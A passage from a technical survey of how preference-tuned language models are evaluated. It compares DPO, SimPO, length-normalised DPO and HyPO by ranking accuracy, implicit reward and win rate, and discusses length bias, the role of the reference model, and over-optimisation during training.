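| HH-RLHF (helpfulness conversations), test | 46.0% / 49.9% | 46.2% / 49.5% | 46.5% / 50.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences (Reddit answers), test | 23.9% / 40.6% | 23.5% / 43.9% | 23.4% / 42.5% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 65.9% / 81.5% | 78.9% / 94.3% | 79.6% / 95.1% |

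On the Reddit test pairs, all 14 models, including GPT-2 and a tuned model with 7 billion parameters, score between 23.1% and 24.8% by total log-probability. With such different models scoring so close together, the results mostly reflect the pairs. On the synthetic dataset, however, the better models score clearly higher than GPT-2.

Switching from totals to per-token values raises Zephyr's scores after DPO by 4 to 19 points, while DPO changed no score in the table by more than 1.4 points. With 1,000 sampled pairs per dataset, the standard error of a single accuracy is about 1.6 points, so these results give no good evidence that DPO changed Zephyr's rankings. Even on UltraFeedback, the dataset used for Zephyr's DPO training, its per-token score only rose from 2.7% to 3.5%. That score measures how often a model puts four responses in exactly the right order, which random guessing would do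 4.2% of the time.

Length normalisation doesn't completely remove the effect of length. Meng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.59 between the length of held-out responses and their average log-likelihood under a DPO-trained model, so longer responses tended to have higher averages. Part of the rise from about 42% to 54% on AlpacaFarm may therefore come from replacing one length bias with another.

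The treatment of ties also changes the score. When Chen and colleagues put the evenly split AlpacaFarm pairs back in, and counted the model correct on them only if it gave both responses nearly equal likelihood, Zephyr's per-token accuracy dropped from 54% to 42%. A reported ranking accuracy therefore means little without the length convention and the tie rule, and ideally it should also come with the untuned model's score on the same pairs.

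### With and without the reference model

Adding the reference model back turns ranking accuracy into reward accuracy and usually raises the scores. *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark that tests reward models on subtle errors and differences of style, includes four DPO models trained on different preference datasets, with Tulu 2 13B as the reference model. They score 62.1%, 59.9%, 58.8% and 57.5% by implicit reward and, in the same order, 54.4%, 53.6%, 44.6% and 47.8% without the reference model. The last two fall below chance and swap places, so a developer choosing between their training datasets would pick a different one depending on the measure.

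*RewardBench* also shows a clear drop for ten DPO models. Its chosen responses are similar in length to the rejected ones or shorter, so the drop cannot come from totals penalising long chosen responses. A more likely cause is that raw likelihood still partly reflects how likely each response was before tuning, which the preference labels did not influence.

Two measures with similar average accuracy could still disagree about individual pairs. To check this, Meng and colleagues took a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback and sorted the training pairs by whether the implicit reward ranked them correctly and whether the average log-likelihood did. Among pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly, the average log-likelihood ranked almost half incorrectly. The result would be about the same if the average log-likelihood were unrelated to the implicit reward and right half the time. Knowing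 that the implicit reward ranked a pair correctly was therefore almost useless for predicting which response the tuned model gave the higher likelihood per token.

Meng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to a mismatch between DPO's reward and the likelihood that guides generation. Their table alone cannot establish this, because its two measures differ in both the reference model and length normalisation. Adding the total log-likelihood and the length-normalised reward would show how much of the disagreement comes from each difference. The pairs also come from the training set, on which DPO directly trained the implicit reward to rank answers correctly. The table also doesn't separate good but unusual answers, which may rightly remain improbable, from pairs where the model still assigns a higher likelihood to a bad answer.

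### One checkpoint, three scores

A recent model card has all three of the main accuracies for a single set of weights. The card, hosted by FriendliAI, describes a version of Qwen3-4B-Instruct that a developer called yavuz-ai tuned with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with $\beta = 0.1$. On 500 held-out pairs, the results were:

| Measure | Accuracy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability, no reference model | 49.8% | 45.4% to 54.2% |
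| Log-probability per token, no reference model | 59.2% | 54.9% to 63.5% |
| Implicit reward | 66.6% | 62.5% to 70.7% |

The intervals are calculated from the sample size, which gives a standard error of about 2.2 points. Since the three scores come from the same 500 pairs, the gaps between them depend on how often the measures disagree. Even in the least favourable case, the 16.8-point gap between the first and last rows is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 7.4-point gap between the last two rows is less certain, at around two standard errors.

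The developer saw the 49.8% first and took it for a failed training run, then concluded that it was "a measurement bug, not a training bug". The model did not change between the two readings. The developer also reports reproducing the result on an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model.

The word "bug" is fair if the purpose was to find out whether DPO had learned from the labels, because DPO trains the implicit reward. But 49.8% is also a correct measurement of how often the tuned model gives the chosen response a higher total probability than the rejected one. It would be useful to have the untuned model's score on the same pairs. If that had been 45%, the ranking accuracy would also have shown some progress.

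The size of the training effect helps explain why ranking accuracy appeared to change so little. The card defines the implicit reward without $\beta$, so its average margin of +6.30 appears to be in units of log-probability. (Multiplied by 0.1, it would be 0.63, close to the 0.66 on the Zephyr card.) Reference margins are much larger. Yang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 46.7 for a different model. If Qwen's reference margins are spread about as widely around zero, an average shift of 6.3 would raise ranking accuracy by only about five points. The same shift is enough to make the reward margin positive on two thirds of the pairs, because all reward margins start at zero.

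Length only roughly cancels in the implicit reward, although the developer states that it cancels. Both log-probabilities cover the same tokens, but a small change in confidence that is the same for every token still adds up over a long response. Length normalisation alone closed more than half of the gap between the first score and the last, although the developer reports that the data did not support a length explanation.

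### What papers in 2026 report as alignment

Published papers differ in the same way as the one developer's model card. Three from 2026 all score fixed responses by likelihood without a reference model, but each handles length differently.

*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a variant of DPO in which $\beta$ varies according to a learned distribution, to reflect that some preferences are stronger than others. It reports win rates and also, for a "deterministic assessment of alignment" without a judge, the difference between the policy's log-probabilities for the preferred and dispreferred responses. It cites *SimPO* for this measure, but *SimPO* divides by length and *MixDPO* does not mention doing so.

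The paper mainly uses the margin to compare MixDPO with DPO on PRISM, a dataset with over 1,500 raters of varied backgrounds. Leaving out the reference model doesn't change the average gain, because both methods start from the same model and are scored on the same pairs, so the reference model's log-probabilities cancel when one margin is subtracted from the other. Length could still affect the gain. If MixDPO raised the log-probability of every token equally, the raw margin would rise on every pair with a longer chosen response.

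The reference model matters more for Imai and colleagues' comparison between groups of raters. Under DPO, education groups with few raters tended to have lower margins, which they interpret as degraded alignment for those groups. These raters may instead have happened to choose longer answers, or answers to which the starting model already assigned low probability, so that their margins were low before preference tuning began. This alternative has not been tested. Subtracting the starting model's margin for each group would distinguish the two explanations and require no further training.

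The win rates Imai and colleagues report are a reason for caution about the margins. One version of MixDPO, which draws $\beta$ from a gamma distribution, beat DPO on PRISM with both models they tested. But on HH-RLHF, its win rate was 58.2% compared with DPO's 69.3% for Pythia 2.8B, and 54.9% compared with 71.6% for Llama 3.2 1B. They compare the two methods' margins only on PRISM, so it is unclear whether the margins would have reflected MixDPO's lower win rates on HH-RLHF.

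In *Assert, don't describe* (June 2026), Brazilek and Dunn interpret the per-token likelihood margin as a model's moral stance. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on short passages about animals, varying one feature of the writing at a time. They trained on plain text rather than preference pairs, but scored the models with the same kind of calculation used for preference-tuned models. The evaluation has 50 questions, each with one answer that favours animal welfare and one that acknowledges the concern but reaches another conclusion. The two answers share most of their vocabulary and differ in length by only 1.26 tokens on average, so switching to total log-probability would probably change little apart from the scale.

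The starting point matters much more. Before fine-tuning, Llama's average margin was +0.774 in favour of the pro-welfare answer. It was +0.688 after fine-tuning on passages that state their claims with certainty, and +0.496 after fine-tuning on tentative versions of the same passages instead. Both fine-tuned models favour animal welfare when judged by likelihood margin. But both moved away from it relative to the starting model, which is the change a reward margin would measure, and the model trained on the confident passages moved less. Brazilek and Dunn report the baseline and make this point themselves.

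The paper's first measure was how well the fine-tuned models predicted the text of questions about animal welfare. By that measure, only two of the ten writing features had strong effects, and both effects nearly vanished once the passages being compared shared the same vocabulary. With the likelihood margin, the measure used in the end, nine of the ten had significant effects on Llama. The conclusion about which features matter depended almost entirely on the measure. The paper describes the likelihood margin as behavioural, but the models never wrote an answer. Its practical advice concerns what users will read, and the link between the margin and that text remains untested.

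In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (September 2026) used DPO to train models to recognise legal answers that the supplied documents support. They scored responses by total log-probability on ContextualJudgeBench, an existing general benchmark, and by log-probability per token on their own legal benchmark. They describe the total as matching the DPO training objective, but that objective subtracts the reference model's log-probability and their score does not. A practical reason to omit the subtraction is that an untuned model's implicit reward is zero on every response, so it would provide no baseline.

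The totals visibly affect the ContextualJudgeBench results. The untuned language models scored between 79% and 92% on question-answering pairs where the better response is the more concise one, but between 24% and 40% where it is the more complete one. Franzone and colleagues recognise that most of the models favour shorter responses, but they did not test how much of this tendency comes from the formula. Per-token scores would probably narrow the gap between the two sets of results, and might well change which model looks best overall.

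The same doubt applies to their analysis of the remaining errors. They examined 40 pairs that their best model got wrong and attributed 55% of the errors to a preference for less complete responses. They explain this preference by the training data, which contained 25 times as many pairs about refusals as about completeness. That may be right, but a total log-probability would produce the same kind of error even in a model that had learned to prefer complete responses. Re-scoring those pairs per token would quickly check this.

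Response lengths in Franzone and colleagues' own benchmark make a clear case for length normalisation. When the documents contain the answer, the preferred response averages 94 tokens and the rejected refusal 11. When they don't, the preferred refusal averages 12 tokens and the rejected answer 104. A rule that always picked the shorter response would therefore do very well on the unanswerable questions and very badly on the answerable ones. Franzone and colleagues note that they have not tested whether the tuned models write better legal answers.

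### Limits of re-scoring

All of these comparisons use existing responses, which the model under test usually didn't write. The HH-RLHF responses come from versions of a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model, the UltraFeedback responses from a mixture of models, and the Stanford responses from people on Reddit. A tuned 7B model would produce almost none of this text, so the probabilities it assigns to these responses may be a poor guide to the answers it does write. In some experiments, Meng and colleagues reduced the problem by having the starting model generate five responses per prompt and a separate reward model pick the best and worst for training. These pairs are closer to what the tuned model would write, though training then moves the model away from them.

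Wrong labels also limit these comparisons. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect measure will score only 75%, and every gap between measures will shrink by half, though their order will stay the same. The Qwen model's 66.6% would then correspond to about 83% on correct labels, and its 49.8% would stay near 50%. Errors that correlate with length are worse, because a judge who overrates long answers will produce labels that favour any measure that does the same. The error rate also varies between datasets. When Franzone and colleagues rebuilt their pairs using other language models as judges, 92% of the preferences stayed the same, only 1% reversed, and the rest became ties or otherwise dropped out. This agreement does not rule out a bias shared by the language models.

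Uneven lengths are the easiest of the three problems to reduce. A researcher can write pairs of nearly equal length, as Brazilek and Dunn did, or report results separately for pairs that happen to match in length. Rewriting existing pairs is riskier. Franzone and colleagues used Ministral-8B, the model with their best results, to lengthen the short refusals or replace them with longer wrong answers. A language model tends to give its own text a high probability, so the rewriting may have replaced a difference in length with a difference in authorship, which also affects a likelihood score.

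## Training experiments that change the reward formula

To find out which implicit reward formula a developer should train on, researchers train copies of one starting model on the same preference pairs with different formulas, then compare the answers the tuned models write. Re-scoring finished models shows only how far the formulas disagree. A language model usually judges the answers, so its biases affect the results. The results are still closer to ordinary use than a reward margin measured on pre-written text.

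### SimPO with and without length normalisation

SimPO replaces DPO's reward with the policy's own log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$. Its loss therefore depends on the length-normalised likelihood margin, $\bar M_{\text{lik}}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,\bar M_{\text{lik}} - \gamma\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin, the amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the rejected response's. For the Mistral-7B base model, Meng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 2.0 and $\gamma$ to 1.6. The loss on a pair then drops below 0.693 only when the chosen response leads by more than 0.8 in log-probability per token. At a lead of 0.8, its tokens are typically 2.2 times as probable as those of the rejected response.

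SimPO differs from DPO in three ways: it drops the reference model, divides by length and adds a target margin. To separate these changes, Meng and colleagues trained several versions in two settings. In the Mistral-Base setting, they fine-tuned the raw model on example conversations and then tuned it on UltraFeedback pairs, whose responses other models wrote. In the Mistral-Instruct setting, they started from the released instruction-tuned model and used pairs of its own responses. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

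| Training objective | Reference model | Per token | Target margin | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | – | 8.4% | 17.1% |
| DPO | yes | no | no | 15.1% | 26.8% |
| Length-normalised DPO | yes | yes | no | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| SimPO without normalisation | no | no | yes | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO with $\gamma = 0$ | no | yes | no | 16.8% | 30.9% |
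| SimPO | no | yes | yes | 21.5% | 32.1% |

Without length normalisation, SimPO's win rate drops by 9.6 points in one setting and 13.0 in the other, falling below DPO's in both. The standard deviations of these win rates are only about 1.0 to 1.4 points, so the choice of prompts can't explain the drop. However, they don't include variation between training runs, and the table seems to report only one run per cell.

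The statistical adjustment for length does not explain the drop either. On Mistral-Base, the raw win rate also fell, from 20.8% to 13.2%. The win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical prompts with no length adjustment, fell from 16.6% to 9.4%. Meng and colleagues found that the model trained without normalisation wrote long, repetitive text. It had also learned little from pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, and its reward margin on those pairs stayed negative.

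A badly scaled $\beta$ may have caused some of the damage in this ablation. Meng and colleagues list the values of $\beta$ they chose for the full method but not for the version without normalisation. A $\beta$ of 2 suits per-token differences of a few tenths, but totals differ by tens or hundreds. The worked example started with a likelihood margin of -140, which gives a gradient weight of practically 1 when multiplied by 2, while a margin of +140 would give practically 0. The weight would then depend almost entirely on the margin's sign, and a target margin of 1.6 would hardly matter.

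The choice of $\beta$ does not seem to explain all of the poor result, because training on total log-probabilities without a reference model looks like a poor choice even with a sensible $\beta$. Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), another method in the same comparison, also trains this way, with $\beta$ tuned between 0.01 and 0.1 and an extra term that raises the likelihood of chosen responses. It reached 9.8% on Mistral-Base and 23.8% on Mistral-Instruct, well below SimPO both times.

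### How much of the length effect the reference model cancels

DPO uses totals too, yet it does better, because subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes the largest part of the length effect. Suppose the reference model gives the tokens of a response an average log-probability of $-a$, and training raises that average by $\delta$. The policy's total is then $|y|(\delta - a)$, while the log-ratio is

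$$\Delta(y) = |y|\,(\delta - a) + |y|\,a = |y|\,\delta$$

The log-ratio no longer contains the term $-a|y|$, which gives long responses a much lower reward at the start of training. But it still multiplies $\delta$ by the number of tokens, so a uniform rise in confidence favours the longer response. Dividing the log-ratio by length leaves only $\delta$. Length also affects the size of the updates, because DPO applies the same weight to every token in a pair, so a 400-token response contributes four times as many token-level gradients as a 100-token one.

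The correlation between length and average log-probability on held-out responses fits this account. Meng and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without normalisation. DPO should fall between the other two if the reference model cancels only part of the length effect. SimPO barely changed the correlation from its value before preference tuning.

These correlations do not predict how long a model's own answers will be, as Meng and colleagues warn in a footnote. On AlpacaEval 2, the DPO version of Mistral-Base wrote answers 21% shorter than SimPO's, although DPO had the higher correlation. Removing normalisation from SimPO made answers 26% longer on Mistral-Base but 6% shorter on Mistral-Instruct. On Arena-Hard, it made them 22% and 26% longer, respectively. One likely reason is that the correlation is calculated on finished texts written by other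 models, whereas the length of a new answer depends on when the policy gives a high probability to stopping.

### Length-normalised DPO

Length-normalised DPO keeps the reference model and puts the length-normalised reward margin into the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\; \log \sigma\big(\bar M_{\text{reward}}\big)$$

If both responses have $L$ tokens, length-normalised DPO is plain DPO with $\beta/L$ in place of $\beta$. With the usual $\beta$ of 5, the effective $\beta$ is 0.1 for a pair of 50-token responses and 0.01 for a pair of 500-token responses. Normalisation therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model on long responses than on short ones, as well as removing the advantage of length within a pair.

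Meng and colleagues found that length normalisation raised DPO's win rate from 15.1% to 21.0% on Mistral-Base, almost level with SimPO, but lowered it from 26.8% to 21.7% on Mistral-Instruct. They note that the UltraFeedback pairs have a strong length bias, whereas the chosen and rejected responses in the Mistral-Instruct pairs have similar lengths, so normalisation had little to correct. That explains the lack of a gain, but not the five-point loss. The uneven effective $\beta$ could have caused the loss, but so could a poor choice of $\beta$, since they do not report the value for these runs.

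The table also allows a comparison that they do not make. Length-normalised DPO has no target margin, so its closest counterpart without a reference model is SimPO with $\gamma = 0$. Compared with that version, keeping the reference model helped by 4.2 points on Mistral-Base and hurt by 9.2 on Mistral-Instruct. Without length normalisation, keeping it helped in both settings, by 3.2 and 7.7 points. The SimPO version in this second comparison does have a target margin, but it is probably too small to matter. Whether the reference model belongs in the reward therefore depends on the data and on how the rest of the formula handles length.

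Developers use length-normalised DPO anyway. It was the final choice for Tulu 3, and Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) used it in *Limite 1B* to train a one-billion-parameter mathematics model. They trained for 140 updates of 128 pairs with $\beta = 5$. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. They normalised for the standard reason but did not train a version with summed log-ratios, so their results do not show how much normalisation contributed.

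The results show that a length-normalised reward doesn't keep answers short. After this stage, the average response was 19% to 59% longer on all seven mathematics benchmarks. Normalisation removes the arithmetic advantage of length, but a model can still learn habits from the chosen responses that make its answers longer, such as checking its work.

The stage's effect on accuracy depended on the context limit used in the evaluation. With a limit of about 65,000 tokens, accuracy fell on four of the seven benchmarks. With twice that limit, it rose on all seven, by 4.2 to 9.5 points. On BeyondAIME, a set of competition-style problems, the stage lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.3% under the shorter limit and raised it from 59.4% to 66.0% under the longer one. The two evaluations also differed in a setting for running requests in parallel, but the obvious explanation is that the model's answers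 were longer after the stage and so more likely to hit the shorter limit.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* comes closer to a clean test. Its experiments train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people marked how strongly they preferred a response as well as which one they preferred. Two of the versions require a larger reward margin for stronger preferences and appear to differ only in whether they normalise the log-ratios. The normalised version uses a $\beta$ of 18.2 instead of 0.05, to offset division by a typical length of 364.5 tokens. A separate reward model, Skywork, compared each version's answers with those of the same plain DPO model:

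| Version | Win rate, 400 prompts (95% interval) | Win rate, 800 prompts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-ratios | 58.1% (53.3% to 62.9%) | 54.8% (51.4% to 58.2%) |
| Log-ratios per token | 62.0% (57.3% to 66.6%) | 56.6% (53.1% to 60.0%) |

The normalised version leads by 3.9 and 1.8 points, but the intervals overlap heavily and each version has only one training run, so this is weak evidence for a small benefit.

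The full method in the same paper also learns a scale for each prompt, which makes the loss more or less sensitive to the margin. The gap is much larger with this method. The normalised version wins 65.3% on the 800 prompts and the summed version wins 55.8%. But normalising also changed the learned scales, and the summed version used scales from a one-billion-parameter model, so length normalisation may not account for most of the gap.

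### Ignoring the reference model when it disagrees with the label

Yuan and colleagues left length alone and changed the role of the reference model. Their remedy for premature satisfaction, which treats negative reference margins as zero, is called Hybrid-DPO or HyPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\; \log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(M_{\text{lik}} - \max(0,\, M_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big)$$

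This loss is the same as ordinary DPO on pairs where the reference model favours the chosen response. On other pairs, it drops below 0.693 only when the policy itself gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one.

They trained DPO and HyPO from the same fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, on the same data and with the same settings, which came from an existing DPO recipe. At the end of training, ranking accuracy by total log-probability was 55.9% for DPO and 60.4% for HyPO. On the AlpacaEval prompts, HyPO's answers beat DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons, which matches DPO's ranking accuracy only by coincidence. With 805 prompts, the 95% interval for the win rate is roughly 52.5% to 59.3%, so HyPO's lead is probably not due to chance for these two models. However, each method was trained only once, and the win rate appears not to be adjusted for length, so longer answers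 could account for part of the lead.

The rise in ranking accuracy follows almost directly from HyPO's design. HyPO changes the loss only on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. For these pairs, it removes the negative reference margin from the ideal likelihood margin in Theorem 3.1, so the ideal policy ranks a pair correctly whenever most raters prefer the chosen response. The win rate is therefore the more independent evidence, and it moved in the same direction as ranking accuracy. This gives some support for using ranking accuracy as a guide when the starting model and the data are the same.

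Larger updates could also explain HyPO's win rate. With $\beta = 0.01$, HyPO's first step gives a pair with a reference margin of -50 a weight of 0.62 and one with a margin of -100 a weight of 0.73, while DPO gives both 0.5. Plain DPO with a somewhat higher learning rate might have closed part of the gap, but a comparison with identical settings can't test that.

HyPO's main result, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, comes from a version that also uses a SimPO-tuned model as the reference and adds a fixed target margin of 10. In an ablation on two Llama-3 models, this version beat DPO by 8.9 points on average, and removing both additions reduced that lead by 4.2 points. Ignoring negative reference margins therefore accounts for about 4.7 points, slightly more than half of the gain.

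### Grading each method by its own reward

Meng and colleagues also report that SimPO has a higher reward accuracy than DPO on held-out pairs, and take this as a sign that SimPO's reward generalises better. But they graded each model by the reward it was trained on, so the two figures measure different things. DPO's figure is ordinary reward accuracy, while SimPO's is the same as length-normalised ranking accuracy.

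On the Qwen model card, the same switch of formula changed the score of the same weights by seven points, so a gap between two models scored with different formulas may be partly or entirely due to the formulas.

The two measures also start from different values: 50% for reward accuracy (with ties counted as half right) and the untuned model's own score for SimPO's measure. Suppose, for illustration, that the untuned model ranks 58% of pairs correctly by average log-probability per token, and that SimPO raises this to 66% while DPO raises its own measure from 50% to 64%. SimPO would have the higher final score even though DPO improved more. Length could also raise SimPO's score, because the SimPO model tends to give longer responses a higher average log-probability and the chosen responses are usually longer.

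Scoring both models with both formulas would be a fairer test and would need no further training. SimPO does not use a reference model, but researchers can compute log-ratios afterwards using the model its training started from. Meng and colleagues found that the DPO model ranked only about half of its training pairs correctly under SimPO's per-token reward, but they give no matching figure for the SimPO model under DPO's reward.

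Even the complete comparison might not settle much, because each model would probably do best on the formula it was trained to optimise. Yuan and colleagues scored DPO and HyPO with the same formula, but it was the one closer to HyPO's objective. A better way to compare models is to use a measure that neither loss contains, such as the quality of newly written answers. SimPO beats DPO on answer quality in the experiments of Meng and colleagues, so the case for SimPO doesn't depend on its reward accuracy. Their tuning results are another reason not to rely on reward accuracy, because raising $\gamma$ kept increasing it after SimPO's win rate had begun to fall.

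### Whether the formula matters after equal tuning

SimPO's lead over DPO also has to be set against everything else that varies between training runs. Yuan and colleagues closely followed the SimPO experiments, with the same model families, prompts and judge, and retrained both methods. These are the length-controlled win rates from the two papers:

| Setting | DPO, Meng and colleagues | SimPO, Meng and colleagues | DPO, Yuan and colleagues | SimPO, Yuan and colleagues |
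|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1% | 21.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8% | 32.1% | 35.1% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2% | 22.0% | 24.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3% | 44.7% | 40.9% | 46.0% |

Within each paper, SimPO leads in every setting, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. But the DPO models of Yuan and colleagues beat the SimPO models of Meng and colleagues in three of four settings. Differences in implementation and tuning can therefore affect win rates as much as the formula does, so a win rate from one paper is a poor baseline for a method in another.

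Some single training choices matter even more. When Meng and colleagues varied only the learning rate of SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate ranged from 38.8% to 53.7%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 77.9% at the lowest learning rate to 57.4% at the highest. Using a stronger reward model to label the training pairs raised DPO's win rate from 40.3% to 48.2%, a larger gain than switching from DPO to SimPO gave on the original labels.

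Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested whether the reward formula still matters when every method uses the same pipeline and is tuned thoroughly. They gave each method the same supervised training first, added a $\beta$ to those that lacked one, and tried at least six values of $\beta$ and four learning rates. They mainly trained 3B and 8B Llama models on UltraFeedback and a summarisation task, with further tests on Mistral 7B and on mathematics with 7B and 14B Qwen models.

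The experiments compared two families of reward: DPO's log-ratio to the reference model, and the log-odds $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At a log-probability of -1.30 per token, for example, $p$ is 0.27 and the log-odds are -0.98. The log-odds reward is closely related to SimPO's, since it has no reference model and is normalised for length. Switching between the two families therefore changes the treatment of both length and the reference model.

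The choice of reward formula mattered less than whether the loss was pairwise or pointwise. After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse. Pairwise losses, such as those of DPO and SimPO, gave better models than pointwise losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, while a pointwise loss pushes the chosen response's reward up and the rejected one's down separately, whatever the gap between them.

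This conflicts with SimPO's clear lead in the other two papers. The amount of tuning may explain part of the disagreement. For DPO, Meng and colleagues tried three values of $\beta$ and Yuan and colleagues tried two, so a wider search may have found better DPO models. The starting models also differ, and SimPO's lead does not always hold on new ones. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, SimPO beat DPO on 58.9% of 800 prompts according to the Skywork reward model, but on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, its length-controlled win rate was 15.3%, compared with 16.4% for DPO.

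Gorbatovski and colleagues' finding is compatible with SimPO's length ablation, though. Both of their reward families correct for length, either by subtracting a reference model's log-probability or by dividing by the number of tokens. The version of SimPO that failed badly did neither. A developer probably has to correct for length, but the choice between the two corrections matters less than the learning rate, $\beta$ and the quality of the labels. A thorough hyperparameter search takes many training runs, and a developer who can run only a few may care more about how easy a formula is to tune. Yuan and colleagues left length normalisation out of HyPO, citing its sensitivity to hyperparameters.

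## Following the measures through a training run

Comparing finished models gives only one point per run, so it can't show when two measures began to diverge. Several teams have recorded the measures at intervals during training, or across a series of runs that differ in one setting. In these experiments, margins and accuracies often keep improving after the model's answers have started to get worse.

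### Falling loss, mostly unchanged rankings

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three random seeds for each model. They followed 1,000 of the training pairs and sorted them by whether the reference model and the current policy each ranked them correctly.

In the Pythia run described most fully, the loss fell and the reward margin rose steadily on every group of pairs except those that the policy had ranked correctly at first and later got wrong. Yet at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the policy had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked incorrectly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the validation loss had begun to rise, by which point a developer would normally have stopped training.

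Theorem 4.1 predicts this result when reference errors are large. The result also limits how much ranking accuracy can change in a normal run. The untuned Pythia model ranks about 47% of HH-RLHF training pairs correctly by total log-probability. If accuracy was similar at the start of DPO, correcting a tenth of the errors would add only about five percentage points, minus any loss from pairs that went from right to wrong.

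### Where ranking accuracy and win rate part

Chen and colleagues then compared the Pythia model's ranking accuracy with its win rate. At successive checkpoints, the model answered 500 prompts from the training data, and GPT-4 judged its answers against the reference model's. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy continued to rise. A win rate from 500 prompts has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, so a dip at one checkpoint could be noise, and the evidence for a decline is the reversal of the trend across checkpoints.

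Training time alone could explain this pattern, because later checkpoints are also further from the reference model. A second experiment partly separates the two by changing how strongly the reference model counts in the loss. With $s$ for the strength of the reference term, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_s = -\,\mathbb{E}\; \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(M_{\text{lik}} - s\,M_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $s = 0$ removes the reference model. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia models with nine values of $s$ from 0 to 2.

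The value of $s$ determines which pairs get the most weight in training. With $\beta = 0.1$, a pair that the reference model gets wrong by 50 has a weight at the first step of 0.99 when $s = 0$, 0.5 when $s = 1$ and 0.007 when $s = 2$. For a pair that the reference model gets right by 50, these weights are reversed. Training with a low $s$ therefore works mainly to reverse the reference model's wrong rankings, while training with a high $s$ mainly strengthens rankings that were already correct.

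Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction across the runs with $s$ of 1.25 or more, where the reference model had the most influence. This fits the idea that the two measures agree near the reference model, but only four of the nine $s$ values are in that range. Chen and colleagues also measured distance by how far the model's weights had moved, which is a rough guide to how differently it writes.

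This result may seem to conflict with HyPO, which drops the reference term on wrongly ranked pairs and raised both ranking accuracy and win rate. Both findings could be right if the HyPO model had not yet moved far enough from its reference model for the two measures to diverge. Checking this would require measuring that distance the same way in both experiments.

### A larger target margin

Meng and colleagues varied SimPO's target margin $\gamma$ and recorded reward accuracy on held-out pairs and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. As $\gamma$ increased, reward accuracy kept rising, while the win rate rose and then fell.

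Larger targets also lowered the average log-likelihood of chosen responses and widened the spread of reward margins. Meng and colleagues suggest a trade-off between learning the true rewards accurately and keeping the model's likelihoods well calibrated, but they leave this for future work.

The sweep weakens the explanation that the gap between reward accuracy and answer quality comes from a mismatch between DPO's reward and the likelihood that guides generation. SimPO's reward matches that likelihood, yet its reward accuracy and win rate still diverge. Matching the reward to the likelihood therefore isn't enough to make reward accuracy a reliable indicator of answer quality.

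### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In RLHF, a policy can keep gaining reward from an explicit reward model while its answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the same pattern in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. SLiC's loss on a pair drops to zero once the reward margin reaches a fixed value.

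The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones at four checkpoints during training and at the end of one pass through the data. The researchers plotted the win rates against the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model.

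For all three methods, the win rate rose with divergence and then fell. Among the 6.9B models, most runs with a weak constraint on divergence reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data, then got worse as they diverged further. The 1B models began to deteriorate almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted these results with a formula from earlier work on RLHF. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence and two fitted constants $a$ and $b$, the predicted quality is

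$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

This formula rises until $\log d = a/b - 1$ and then falls. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as this formula. The results therefore support a rise and fall but don't single out this formula.

*Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found a similar pattern in larger models. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC's. They tracked the log-probability per token of chosen and rejected responses, without a reference model. They judged new answers to 433 prompts by using a closed reward model to compare them with answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

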